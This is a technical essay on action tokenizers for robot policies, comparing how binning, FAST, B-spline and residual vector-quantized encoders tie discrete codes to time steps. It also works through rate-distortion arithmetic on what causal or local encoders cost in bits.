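# Causal and local encoders in vector-quantized action tokenizers for robot policies

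## How action tokenizers work, and what it means for a code to have a time window

An action tokenizer is the part of a robot policy that turns a short stretch of continuous movement into a few discrete symbols, called codes, and turns codes back into movement. Many recent policies need one because they are built on language models, which output discrete tokens one at a time, while a robot arm is controlled with real numbers. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that tokens also help when several different actions would be valid, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that regresses onto numbers tends to average these actions, and the average may be invalid, whereas a policy that outputs tokens can pick one of them.

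We can define which moments of a movement a single code belongs to by either the actions the encoder uses to compute it or the actions the decoder produces from it. These two sets of actions may differ.

A robot arm with a gripper might need a new action fifteen times a second. An action is commonly a list of seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. Policies usually predict several future actions at once, called an action chunk. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) explains that chunks make it easier to produce actions that are consistent over time and reduce compounding error. At this rate, a chunk of 32 steps holds 224 numbers and lasts about two seconds. The robot may execute the whole chunk, or only the first few steps, before it takes a new observation and the policy predicts again.

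### From a chunk to codes and back

The chunk is a table $A$ of $H$ steps by $D$ numbers. The encoder, usually a neural network, turns $A$ into $n$ vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, called latents, where $n$ is usually much smaller than $H$. The quantizer replaces each latent with one or more codes from a finite list, and the decoder turns the codes back into a chunk $\hat A$. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the average difference between $A$ and $\hat A$.

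Vector quantization (VQ) keeps a codebook of $K$ learned vectors and picks the nearest one:

$$c = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert_2$$

The code is the index $c$, and the decoder receives $e_c$ in place of $z$. Picking the nearest codebook entry is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds two loss terms that keep $e_c$ and $z$ close, one pulling $e_c$ towards $z$ and the other pulling $z$ towards $e_c$.

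Residual vector quantization (RVQ) does this in stages. The first codebook codes the latent, the next codes the error that remains, and so on:

$$r^0 = z, \qquad c^i = \arg\min_j \lVert r^{i-1} - e^i_j \rVert_2, \qquad r^i = r^{i-1} - e^i_{c^i}, \qquad \hat z = \sum_i e^i_{c^i}$$

Lee and colleagues use two RVQ stages and find that the first code sorts actions into coarse clusters while the second fills in detail. All RVQ stages work on the same latent, so RVQ gives more codes without dividing time more finely. If a latent depends on the whole chunk, each of its codes can too.

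Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) has no learned codebook. Mete, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *QueST*, describe it as squashing a latent of a few coordinates into a bounded range and rounding each coordinate:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor \alpha/2 \rfloor \odot \tanh(z)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ lists the number of levels per coordinate. With five levels, $2\tanh(z)$ lies between −2 and 2 and rounds to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. An even number of levels needs a half-step shift, or the rounding produces one value too many. Four coordinates with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 possible codes. Learned codebooks often leave many entries unused, which FSQ largely avoids.

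These quantizers all process each latent separately, so a latent's codes depend on the same stretch of the chunk as the latent itself.

With the tokenizer frozen, the encoder converts every demonstration chunk into a sequence of target codes $C$, and the policy learns to predict that sequence from the observation $O$, usually one code after another:

$$p(C \mid O) = \prod_i p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, O)$$

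On the robot, only the policy and the decoder run. The encoder's influence survives in the targets on which the policy trained.

### Encoder window and decoder span

The encoder window of a code is the set of time steps whose actions can change that code. Its decoder span is the set of time steps whose reconstructed actions change when only that code changes.

Suppose a chunk has four steps, with one number per step, and is encoded as two codes. The encoder averages steps 1 and 2 and rounds the result to get the first code, then does the same with steps 3 and 4 to get the second. Each code therefore has an encoder window of two steps. Suppose the decoder places the two averages at times 1.5 and 3.5, draws a straight line through them and reads all four actions off the line. The codes (0, 4) then decode to −1, 1, 3, 5. Changing the second code to 8 changes the output to −2, 2, 6, 10. Every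 action changes, including those at steps 1 and 2, which the encoder didn't use to compute the second code. With the same encoder, a simpler decoder that repeats each average over its own two steps would decode (0, 4) to 0, 0, 4, 4, and changing the second code to 8 would change only steps 3 and 4.

The encoder window can be bounded on one side or on both. An encoder is *causal in time* if no code depends on actions later than its own position. It is *local* if every code depends only on actions within a fixed distance. Suppose a causal encoder turns 32 steps into eight latents, each nominally standing for four steps. The first latent can depend only on steps 1 to 4, but the eighth can depend on all 32.

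*ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokenizer that uses no neural network and is causal but not local. It encodes each step as one of a few fixed motions, chosen to correct the error left by earlier steps. In the paper's worked example, the fixed motions are 10 mm apart and the hand makes three movements of 3.4 mm. The first movement rounds to 0, leaving 3.4 mm uncorrected. The second brings the total to 6.8 mm, which rounds to 10 and leaves −3.2 mm. The third brings it to 0.2 mm, which rounds to 0, so the symbols are 0, 10, 0. If the first movement had been zero, the symbols would have been 0, 0, 10. The second and third symbols would change even though their own movements stayed the same. The tokenizer is causal because no symbol depends on a later movement, but its window has no fixed limit because leftover error can carry forward for any number of steps.

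A decoder's span also depends on whether an action means a motion or a position. The same tokenizer's decoder adds each motion to the position reached so far. Swapping one symbol changes a single motion and therefore every later position of the hand.

### What convolutions and attention do to the window

For a neural encoder one can work out the widest possible window from the layers. A convolution computes each output from $k$ neighbouring inputs, where $k$ is the kernel size, and then moves on by $s$ inputs, the stride. For a stack of them the width in time steps starts at 1, and each layer adds its kernel size minus 1, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it:

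$$R = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{m<l} s_m$$

The formula multiplies each layer's contribution by the strides of the layers before it because neighbouring outputs of an earlier layer are already several time steps apart. Two layers with kernel size 4 and stride 2 give a window of 1 + 3 + 3 × 2 = 10 steps. Their combined stride is 4, so 32 steps become eight latents, each with a nominal window of four steps. The true window of ten steps is 2.5 times as wide, and neighbouring latents share six of those steps.

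Padding determines where those ten steps lie. If it is split equally between the two sides, the window covers the nominal four steps plus three before and three after, so the encoder is local but not causal. If all the padding is at the start, the six extra steps are in the past, so the encoder is both local and causal.

Attention can widen this window. An attention layer computes each latent's new value as a weighted sum over all latents, unless a mask excludes some. A single unmasked layer extends the window to the whole chunk, however narrow the convolutions beneath it. A causal mask removes later latents from the sum, but the window still extends to everything earlier. A sliding mask keeps only the latent itself and the $w - 1$ before it, so each layer adds $(w - 1)$ times the downsampling factor to the window. Two such layers with $w = 3$ on top of the convolutions above widen the window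 to 10 + 2 × (2 × 4) = 26 steps, which is still bounded but covers most of a 32-step chunk.

A normalization layer that computes its mean and variance over time makes every latent depend on every time step, even if all of the network's convolutions are narrow.

The decoder determines which time steps each code can affect. Mete and colleagues gave their tokenizer, QueST, a causal encoder and a decoder in which every time step attends to all the codes. They chose this decoder because, in their view, a single code means nothing by itself and only a sequence of codes describes a motion. As a result, the first code can encode only the first few steps (its window) but affect every decoded step in the chunk (its span).

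### Binning, FAST and BEAST as reference points

Three tokenizers that learn no codebook show the range of possibilities, and the simplest is per-step binning. Pertsch and colleagues describe the usual method, which divides the range of each action dimension into equal bins, most often 256, and writes one token per dimension per step. Each token's window and span are therefore the same single step of one dimension.

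Binning produces long token sequences, and models learn poorly from them at high sampling rates. Dong and colleagues count 105 tokens a second for seven dimensions at 15 Hz. Pertsch and colleagues trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four points, and sampled the same curve at 25 to 800 steps. With binned tokens, the error rose with the sampling rate until the model just copied its first value over and over. When steps are short, each value is nearly the same as the one before it, so the next token adds almost no information and copying already gives a low loss.

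FAST, their alternative, goes to the other extreme. It rescales each dimension by fixed statistics of the training data and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of cosine waves:

$$\hat A_{k,d} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A_{t,d} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\left(t + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right)$$

FAST then scales and rounds the coefficients, lists them from low frequency to high, and compresses the list with byte-pair encoding, which merges values that often appear next to each other into single tokens. Each coefficient is a sum over all $H$ steps, and each cosine wave runs the length of the chunk when the decoder adds it back in, so both the window and the span are the whole chunk. The merging also crosses action dimensions, so one token can carry parts of several joints' motion. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) truncated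 the token sequence and found that the first five FAST tokens alone gave a reasonable reconstruction of chunks from RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

*BEAST* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lies in between. It encodes a chunk with B-splines, smooth curves that are weighted sums of overlapping bumps, and produces the same number of tokens for every chunk. Each weight, called a control point, moves the curve only where its bump is above zero. A bump of degree $p$ covers at most $p + 1$ of the intervals into which the spline divides the chunk. This limit follows from the recursion that builds the bumps, given in *LAST* (2026), which also fits splines to robot actions.

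A control point's span can still be wide. *LAST* uses degree 4 for position and rotation, so a chunk with ten control points has only six intervals, and the control points in the middle each affect five of them. *LAST* finds the control points by least squares. Because the bumps overlap, the best value for one control point depends on its neighbours, whose best values depend on theirs. Changing one action can therefore shift every control point, though distant ones usually shift very little. Each control point has a bounded span but an unbounded window, the reverse of the straight-line example.

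For the gripper, which is mostly either open or closed, *LAST* uses degree 0. Degree-0 bumps do not overlap, each control point is the mean of its own interval, and window and span are equal again.

### Two tests

The layer arithmetic gives an upper limit on a code's window. One can measure how much of that window a trained tokenizer uses by changing one action in a real chunk, encoding the chunk again and recording which codes differ. Repeating this for every time step in many chunks produces a grid that shows which steps affect which codes.

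If changing a movement changes a code, the code depends on that movement, but an unchanged code is only weak evidence of independence because rounding hides small effects. In the 3.4 mm example, setting the first movement to zero left the first symbol unchanged, even though that symbol depends on the first movement. Trying changes of several sizes, or comparing the latents before the quantizer rounds them, can reveal such effects. With RVQ, one should record the codes separately for each stage, because a change in the first code alters the error passed to the next stage and tends to change the later codes too.

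The companion test measures a code's span by encoding a real chunk, replacing one code while holding the rest fixed, decoding the result, and recording which actions changed and by how much. The amount matters because a code with a short span can still cause a large error. Chen and colleagues show that when a policy predicts a sequence other than the target, the resulting action error can be arbitrarily large, because neither the tokenizer's training loss nor the policy's limits it. Testing several replacements per code is better than testing one, since the decoder will never have trained on some of the resulting combinations.

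A fair swap test on FAST exchanges only tokens that expand to the same number of coefficients, because this number varies between tokens and the decoder needs exactly $H \times D$ coefficients in total. *OAT* (2026), which proposes a learned tokenizer with codes ordered from coarse to fine, explains that if a token worth two coefficients replaces one worth three, every later coefficient shifts out of position. The test then measures a huge span unrelated to the token's content, or the sequence does not decode at all. Wrong counts can also be common without any swap. *ReAT* (2026) describes a check of one FAST policy on 300 held-out windows of a bucket-stacking task, each of which needed 112 coefficients. All 300 sequences encoded from expert actions decoded properly. When the policy generated the sequences by sampling, 263 had the wrong count and did not decode; with greedy generation, 251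 failed in this way.

The swap test also excludes the policy. On a robot, the policy uses each predicted code to predict the next, so a wrong code affects both the decoded actions and the codes that follow.

### What a bounded code is for

Suppose the gripper closes at step 9 of a 32-step chunk, while the fingers are still above the cup, and we want to know which predicted code caused it. With binning, this is quick to find. For example, *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) gives the gripper its own binary token at every time step, so we can look up the gripper token for step 9 and see how much probability the policy assigned to it. With a learned tokenizer that uses eight codes, each spanning four steps, we would check the third code. If each code spans all 32 steps, we would have to check all eight, and the error may not come from any single one.

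Only the decoder span narrows the list of codes that could have caused the accident, because the encoder is not running when the accident happens. The encoder window helps when the inspector then asks what the third code meant in the training data. If the window is short, the inspector can collect the short snippets of demonstration that produced the code and check whether they show a hand closing on an object. With a causal encoder and a decoder that spreads every code over the chunk, the inspector can collect these snippets, at least for the early codes, but cannot narrow the list.

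Recent work analyzes vision-language-action models (VLAs, policies that take in images and an instruction and output actions) token by token, and much of it assumes the binned layout. *SCALE* (2026) describes this layout for OpenVLA, a widely used open model, as seven tokens per control step, one for each coordinate of the movement and rotation and one for the gripper. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) scores a policy's uncertainty from the probability and entropy of the token for each degree of freedom, and *AWARE* (2026) keeps a separate entropy for each element of the action. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) stores one internal activation per environment step, from that step's last action token. All of these methods need tokens that line up with a step or an element of the action, which codes that describe a whole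 chunk do not.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, project a VLA's activations onto its token vocabulary, find directions that correspond to notions such as speed, and change the robot's behaviour by acting on them. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) observes that such methods, which come from language models, rely on a vocabulary that people can read. A code in a learned codebook, such as code 412, has no readable meaning until someone has established what it does, and the two tests are a way to begin. Other work studies the effect of the inputs. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) swaps internal activations between runs and finds, for example, that the noun in the instruction determines which object the arm goes for. This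 helps explain why a robot reaches for the wrong object more than why it acts at the wrong moment.

Two studies use π0-FAST, a VLA that predicts actions as FAST tokens, so both had to deal with codes that span the chunk. One, *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025), uses the model's uncertainty about each token to detect when the robot needs help. Because the tokens do not correspond one-to-one with actions in the chunk, it feeds the uncertainties of the whole sequence to a small classifier that judges the chunk as a unit. Trained on step-by-step labels, the classifier called for help at 47% of steps in failed episodes and 5% in successful ones, against 12% and 3% for a calibrated threshold on entropy. Token-level uncertainty is therefore useful even when tokens do not correspond to particular times, but the classifier flags a whole chunk rather than a moment within it.

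Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, come closest to the swap test on a working robot. They overwrote the first few FAST tokens with tokens for a push in a chosen direction, let the policy complete the sequence, and recorded which of four blocks the arm picked up. Overwriting one token sent the arm to the intended block in 38% of trials, and overwriting two did so in every trial. Moving the two tokens later in the sequence, towards the higher frequencies, weakened the steering, though the arm still picked up and placed a block. Because the policy fills in the rest of the sequence after each intervention, these figures mix the decoder's response with the policy's own. They still show that one can steer a robot through its codes when the codes describe the shape of a whole movement. Changing the timing this way is harder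 because each FAST coefficient alters the gripper's signal over the entire chunk, so delaying a gripper movement from step 9 to step 12 would require changing several coefficients together.

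## What a bounded window costs in bits: a worked example with two time steps

Codes that each describe a short stretch of time are easier to inspect, but they need more bits. A robot's hand rarely changes speed much in a fifteenth of a second, so each action predicts the next one well. When two codes describe neighbouring steps and neither can use information from the other's step, both have to contain whatever the steps have in common. If the hand moves steadily to the right, for example, both codes record the same direction and speed.

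The gripper is an extreme case. Suppose it is open before a 32-step chunk begins, closes at most once, and does not reopen within the chunk. A separate code for each step takes one bit per step, or 32 bits. But only 33 such chunks exist, since the gripper either closes at one of the 32 steps or stays open, so a single code for the whole chunk needs just over five bits.

### Rate and distortion

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits an encoder can use while keeping the decoder's average error within a set limit. The number of bits is called the rate, and the average error, here squared error, is called the distortion. A code chosen from a list of $K$ entries carries $\log_2 K$ bits, so a list of 1,000 entries gives about ten bits.

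For a number that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, Stanford Data Compression Class' *Lecture 13* gives the lowest possible rate at squared error $D$ as

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{for } D \le \sigma^2$$

and zero above that. Each extra bit divides the squared error by four. Once the allowed error reaches the variance, the decoder can output the mean every time and needs no bits at all. The formula is a limit that encoders approach by coding long lists of such numbers together, which is why it can give fractions of a bit. The Gaussian is also the hardest case: as Girod, in *Rate Distortion Theory*, notes, other distributions with the same variance need fewer bits for the same error.

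### Two steps at a fine error

This example uses one coordinate of the hand's movement at two successive steps, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. The allowed squared error is 0.05 per step.

If the tokenizer encodes and decodes each step alone, the formula applies twice:

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} = \log_2 20 = 4.32 \text{ bits}$$

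For joint coding, Stylianou, Charalambous and Charalambous (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Formulas of the Joint RDF*, give a formula that holds when $\rho^2 \le (1-D)^2$. Here 0.81 is below 0.9025, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1-\rho^2}{D^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.19}{0.0025} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 76 = 3.12 \text{ bits}$$

The difference of 1.20 bits is the information that the two steps share, which separate codes encode twice. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.9, this waste would fall to 0.07 bits.

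There is a middle course. The encoder codes the first step alone, for 2.16 bits. Encoder and decoder then both predict the second step as 0.9 times the reconstructed first, and the second code describes only the error of that prediction. Its variance has two parts, one inherited from the error in the first reconstruction and one that the first step could never have predicted:

$$0.81 \times 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.2305$$

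$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.2305}{0.05} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4.61 = 1.10 \text{ bits}$$

The total is 3.26 bits, which saves 88% of the bits wasted by coding the steps separately. Ma and Ishwar prove in *On Delayed Sequential Coding of Correlated Sources* that, for Gaussian steps like these, no scheme does better if the decoder must reconstruct the first step before it receives anything about the second.

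The same arithmetic applies to a 32-step chunk in which each step depends directly only on the previous one, again with correlation 0.9. Coding every step alone takes 69.2 bits, coding each step given the previous one takes 36.3, and coding all the steps jointly takes 32.0. Splitting the chunk into eight blocks of four steps and coding the steps within each block jointly takes 40.4. Each boundary between blocks adds 1.20 bits to the joint total, so a local encoder loses less when its windows are longer and the chunk has fewer boundaries.

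### The same two steps at a coarse error

With an allowed error of 0.2 per step, separate coding takes $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. The joint formula above no longer applies, because 0.81 exceeds $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. It helps to rewrite the two steps as a sum and a difference:

$$s = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

This is a rotation, so it leaves the total squared error unchanged, and $s$ and $d$ are independent. The variance of $s$ is 1.9 and that of $d$ is only 0.1. An equal split of the total allowance of 0.4 would give each an error of 0.2, which is more than $d$ varies in the first place. The encoder therefore spends nothing on $d$, accepts its error of 0.1 and leaves 0.3 for $s$:

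$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1.9}{0.3} = 1.33 \text{ bits}$$

The same course's notes, *Lossy compression theory*, describe this rule, called reverse water-filling, for any number of components. Under this rule, the decoder in the example outputs the same value for both steps, because the joint code keeps what the steps share and drops the change between them.

Coding the second step given the first takes a total of 1.16 + 0.41 = 1.57 bits at this error, which achieves about three quarters of the saving that joint coding offers over separate coding. Separate coding now takes 74% more bits than joint coding, compared with 38% more at the fine error.

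Most tokenizers fix the number of codes and the size of the codebook in advance, so waste appears as error rather than as extra bits. With a budget of 2.32 bits, separate coding gives an error of 0.2 per step. For the joint code,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.19}{D^2} = 2.32 \;\Rightarrow\; D^2 = \frac{0.19}{25} = 0.0076 \;\Rightarrow\; D = 0.087$$

This error is small enough for the first joint formula to apply again. With the same number of bits, the squared error is less than half as large. Coding the second step given the first reaches 0.105.

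### What a later code means without the earlier ones

Suppose the first step decodes to 1.0 and the second code stands for +0.3. The decoder predicts 0.9 from the first step, adds 0.3, and outputs 1.2. If the first step had decoded to −1.0, the prediction would have been −0.9 and the same second code would have produced −0.6. The second code means "0.3 more than the value predicted from the first code", so you cannot tell from it alone whether the hand is moving forwards or backwards.

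The second code's encoder window covers both steps, because the prediction depends on the first step, but its decoder span covers only the second. The first code has a window of one step and a span of two. In a longer chain, the first code's span runs to the end of the chunk, but its effect shrinks with each step. Changing the first decoded value by 1 changes the second by 0.9, the third by 0.81 and the eighth by 0.48.

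Narrow encoder windows need not be expensive in themselves. Wagner, Tavildar and Viswanath (2008), in *Rate Region of the Quadratic Gaussian Two-Encoder Source-Coding Problem*, studied two encoders that each observe one of two correlated values and cannot communicate, while a single decoder receives both messages. The least total rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\beta}{2D^2}, \qquad \beta = 1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{4\rho^2D^2}{(1-\rho^2)^2}}$$

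At an error of 0.05, $\beta$ is 2.107 and the total is 3.16 bits, just above the total for joint coding. This is lower than the sequential scheme's 3.26 bits because the decoder can use both codes for both steps.

An encoder can save bits by sending an ambiguous code that the decoder resolves using the other code. Suppose the encoder rounds its value to a whole number from −8 to 7, which takes four bits, but sends only the remainder after division by 4, which takes two. A remainder of 2 could mean −6, −2, 2 or 6. If the decoder estimates from the other code that the value is near 5, it picks 6. The encoder's input is a single time step, but the decoder needs both codes to recover the value.

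A neural encoder would have to learn this wrap-around mapping, which seems unlikely with gradient training because the code has to jump back to its starting value at regular intervals. If each encoder sends a plain noisy copy of its own step and the decoder combines the two, the total at an error of 0.05 is 4.07 bits. A wide decoder then saves only a quarter of a bit compared with full separation, though it helps more at larger errors.

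| How the two steps are coded | Bits at error 0.05 | Bits at error 0.2 | Error at 2.32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and decoded alone | 4.32 | 2.32 | 0.200 |
| Encoded alone, decoded together, plain codes | 4.07 | 1.85 | 0.146 |
| Second step coded given the first | 3.26 | 1.57 | 0.105 |
| Encoded alone, decoded together, ambiguous codes | 3.16 | 1.45 | 0.094 |
| Encoded and decoded together | 3.12 | 1.33 | 0.087 |

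One-sided dependence therefore needs far fewer bits than full separation, provided that neighbouring steps are strongly correlated and the decoder uses the earlier codes when it reads the later ones. If the decoder read each code in isolation, a causal encoder would save no bits, because it would have to repeat the information the steps share in every code.

### The theory of causal source coding

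A general result on causality from information theory, with a figure of about a quarter of a bit per sample, uses a stricter definition of causal than the one used for action tokenizers. In Neuhoff and Gilbert (1982), *Causal source codes*, each reconstructed sample may depend only on the present and past samples of the original, which restricts the encoder and decoder together. The result therefore does not cover QueST, whose decoder lets the reconstruction of step 1 depend on the action at step 32.

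Neuhoff and Gilbert treated memoryless sources, in which successive samples are independent. They showed that the best causal code quantizes each sample by itself, or alternates between codes that do. Linder and Zamir (2006), in *Causal Coding of Stationary Sources and Individual Sequences With High Resolution*, extended the result to stationary sources with memory, for squared error and in the limit of very small errors. There the best causal code rounds every sample to a uniform grid and compresses the rounded values losslessly. Compared with the best unrestricted code, it loses

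$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{2\pi e}{12} \approx 0.254 \text{ bits per sample}$$

This loss comes from rounding samples one at a time, which divides the space of possible sequences into cubes. A quantizer for long blocks can use rounder cells, which have a lower average error for the same volume. The loss does not come from ignoring correlation. In both papers the lossless compressor may use variable-length codes and the whole sequence, including later samples, so it removes all the redundancy between rounded values.

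The loss behaves differently at coarser errors. Linder and Zamir note that it never exceeds about 0.754 bits per sample and falls to zero at the largest useful error. *Improved Upper Bounds to the Causal Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function* (Derpich and Østergaard, 2012) separates two sources of loss for Gaussian signals. Predicting from an imperfectly reconstructed past loses less than half a bit per sample, and the quantizer's inefficiency adds at most about 0.254 bits. In the 32-step chain at an error of 0.05, the prediction loss is 1.10 − 0.96 = 0.14 bits for each step after the first. Even with the maximum quantizer loss added, each of these steps takes about 1.36 bits, well under the 2.16 bits of separate coding.

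A little lookahead can remove the first loss. Cai, Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Neural Video Coding under Limited Delay*, prove that if each frame depends directly on only the $K$ frames before it, an encoder that sees $K$ frames ahead can match joint coding, provided the allowed errors are small enough and every sequence of frames has nonzero probability. Ma and Ishwar had found the same for Gaussian sources. One step of lookahead would reduce the bits needed for the 32-step chain from 36.3 to 32.0. Cai and colleagues also added lookahead to several neural video codecs and reduced the bits needed for a given picture quality.

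An action tokenizer's encoder works on recorded demonstrations, where later actions are already available, so lookahead doesn't delay the robot the way it delays the picture in live video. The reason to avoid it is to keep each code from depending on later actions.

### Fixed-length codes and the policy that predicts them

Learned tokenizers can fall well short of these limits. The causal results rely on variable-length compression, which uses few bits for common values and more for rare ones. But a code from a fixed codebook uses $\log_2 K$ bits whether the arm is resting or reaching. Linder and Zamir offer only a conjecture for fixed-length codes without delay when the source has memory.

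The best one-bit code for a single standard Gaussian number records its sign and decodes to about ±0.80, for a mean squared error of 0.363. The rate–distortion limit at one bit per number is lower, at 0.25, but approaching it requires coding many numbers together in long blocks. A learned encoder also has to find a good codebook from limited data, and no theorem guarantees that training will find one.

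The 0.254-bit figure is not a lower bound for these tokenizers either. A latent usually describes several steps and all seven dimensions at once, so its quantizer can exploit structure inside the window that sample-by-sample rounding misses. The errors are also not small, since QueST's budget of about 80 bits per 32-step chunk is roughly a third of a bit for each of the chunk's 224 numbers. Measurements on neural audio codecs are a closer guide to how much a trained network loses by being causal.

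The policy can offset some of the waste because it predicts each code from the ones before it. At an error of 0.05, the fully separate codes take 2.16 bits each, or 4.32 bits together. The codes are correlated because the steps are, and the first code carries about 0.95 bits of information about the second. A policy that has learned this correlation has only 3.37 bits of uncertainty across the two codes before it uses the camera image. Each code still has a one-step window and a one-step span.

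But better prediction does not improve the reconstruction. With the budget fixed at 2.32 bits, the separate codes contain only 1.79 bits of distinct information, and the decoded actions have an error of 0.2 even when the policy predicts every code correctly. Redundancy can also make the policy harder to train, as it does with per-step bins at high sampling rates.

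## VQ-BeT and VQ-VLA: residual codes that describe a whole chunk

A learned tokenizer can compress a whole chunk into one latent, instead of dividing the chunk in time, and use several codes to describe that latent with increasing precision. VQ-BeT (Lee et al.) and the later VQ-VLA both work this way. VQ-VLA does so even though it is built from causal convolutions, so a causal encoder does not by itself tie codes to particular times.

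### How VQ-BeT encodes a chunk

VQ-BeT is the successor to the Behavior Transformer, a policy that grouped single actions into clusters with k-means and predicted a cluster plus a small continuous correction. K-means works poorly when actions have many dimensions or when several actions form a chunk, so Lee and colleagues replaced the clusters with residual codes from a learned encoder.

In PushT, one of VQ-BeT's tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Each action is two numbers, the velocity of the robot's hand in the plane, and the policy predicts five actions at once, or ten numbers. *VQ-VLA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes VQ-BeT's encoder as a simple multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every output of a layer can depend on every input. An MLP takes one flat list of numbers, so the five actions enter it joined end to end, and the encoder turns them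 into a latent of 512 numbers.

Two residual codebooks of 16 entries each quantize this latent, and the decoder turns the sum of the two chosen entries back into five actions. The two codes have 16 × 16 = 256 possible combinations, so the tokenizer compresses ten real numbers into eight bits.

Eight bits cannot describe every push exactly. The policy, a transformer that takes in recent observations $O$, therefore has two outputs: one predicts the codes, and the other, called the offset head, predicts a continuous correction $\delta$ to the decoded actions:

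$$\hat A = \mathrm{dec}\big(e^1_{c^1} + e^2_{c^2}\big) + \delta(O)$$

In training, the target for $\delta$ is the difference between the demonstrated chunk and the decoded one. Lee and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found the offset head quite important. The offset also makes the policy harder to inspect, because it moves the hand without changing any code. If the hand overshoots, the offset may be wrong even though both codes are right.

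The training loss gives the first code more weight than the second. In five of the seven settings, an error in the second code counts a tenth as much as an error in the first. Either weighting the two codes equally or using a single codebook made the policy worse.

VQ-BeT did slightly better on PushT than Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise in repeated passes. At the end of the task, the block and target overlapped over 78% of their combined area, compared with 74% for Diffusion Policy. On a real robot in a kitchen, VQ-BeT completed 47 of 50 short tasks and 19 of 30 two-part tasks, compared with 45 and 11 for Diffusion Policy.

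### Two codes with the same window

Both of VQ-BeT's codes describe the same latent, which depends on the whole chunk. To see how residual codes represent a latent together, suppose a chunk has two steps with one number per step, and the latent is that pair of numbers. The first codebook contains the four pairs (±1, ±1), and the second contains the four pairs (±0.3, ±0.3).

The chunk (1.2, −0.6) is nearest to (1, −1) in the first codebook, which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.4). The nearest entry in the second codebook is (0.3, 0.3), so the decoded chunk is (1.3, −0.7). Changing only the second action, from −0.6 to 0.6, changes both codes. The first becomes (1, 1), which leaves an error of (0.2, −0.4), so the second becomes (0.3, −0.3).

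The swap test also shows that each code covers both steps, though the codes differ in the size of the correction they make. Replacing the second code (0.3, 0.3) with (−0.3, −0.3) moves both decoded steps by 0.6, while replacing the first code (1, −1) with (−1, 1) moves both by 2.

Residual quantization can still divide a chunk by time step. If the first codebook contained only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second only (0, 1) and (0, −1), the first code would depend on step 1 alone and the second on step 2 alone. But training is unlikely to find such codebooks, because neighbouring actions are so similar. For two Gaussian steps with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the total squared error before any coding is 2. Using one bit for the sign of each step, with the best decoded values along its own axis, reduces the error to 0.73. Using two residual bits to describe the sum of the steps reduces it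 to 0.32. The sum accounts for most of the movement, so using the second bit to refine it reduces the error more than using that bit to record how the steps differ.

Lee and colleagues' plots of a block-pushing task show the same coarse-to-fine division for single actions. With 12 entries in each codebook, the first codes alone decode to 12 widely spaced actions, and the 144 combinations of first and second codes fill in the areas around them.

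The second code can often be wrong without much harm. In a simulated kitchen where the policy had to reach four goals, Lee and colleagues enlarged both codebooks from 16 to 256 entries. The policy retained about 80% of its previous accuracy on the first code but only about 8% of its previous accuracy on full code combinations. Even so, the average number of goals reached dropped only from 3.78 to 3.61. Each chunk in that task was a single action, so the result concerns only levels of detail. A wrong second code in VQ-BeT slightly alters the whole chunk, whereas in a tokenizer that gave each code its own stretch of time, it would damage one stretch of the movement.

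The policy can predict the two codes at the same time or one after the other. Lee and colleagues call the second method causal because the prediction of the second code depends on the first. The codes run from coarse to fine, and both describe the same actions. A policy that samples the codes independently can pair a coarse movement with a correction that never accompanied it in the data, but Lee and colleagues found no consistent benefit from blocking such pairs.

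### Chunk length as the only limit

VQ-BeT uses an MLP encoder, so the window of each code is as long as the chunk. The only way to shorten it is to encode fewer actions at a time, whereas narrower kernels can shorten the window of a convolutional encoder.

Lee and colleagues mostly used very short chunks. In four of their seven settings, including the real robot, the policy predicted one action at a time. It predicted five actions at a time for PushT, six for a driving task and ten for one of the block-pushing robots. When a chunk is one action, each code's window and span are one time step, as with binning, but the code covers all the action's dimensions together.

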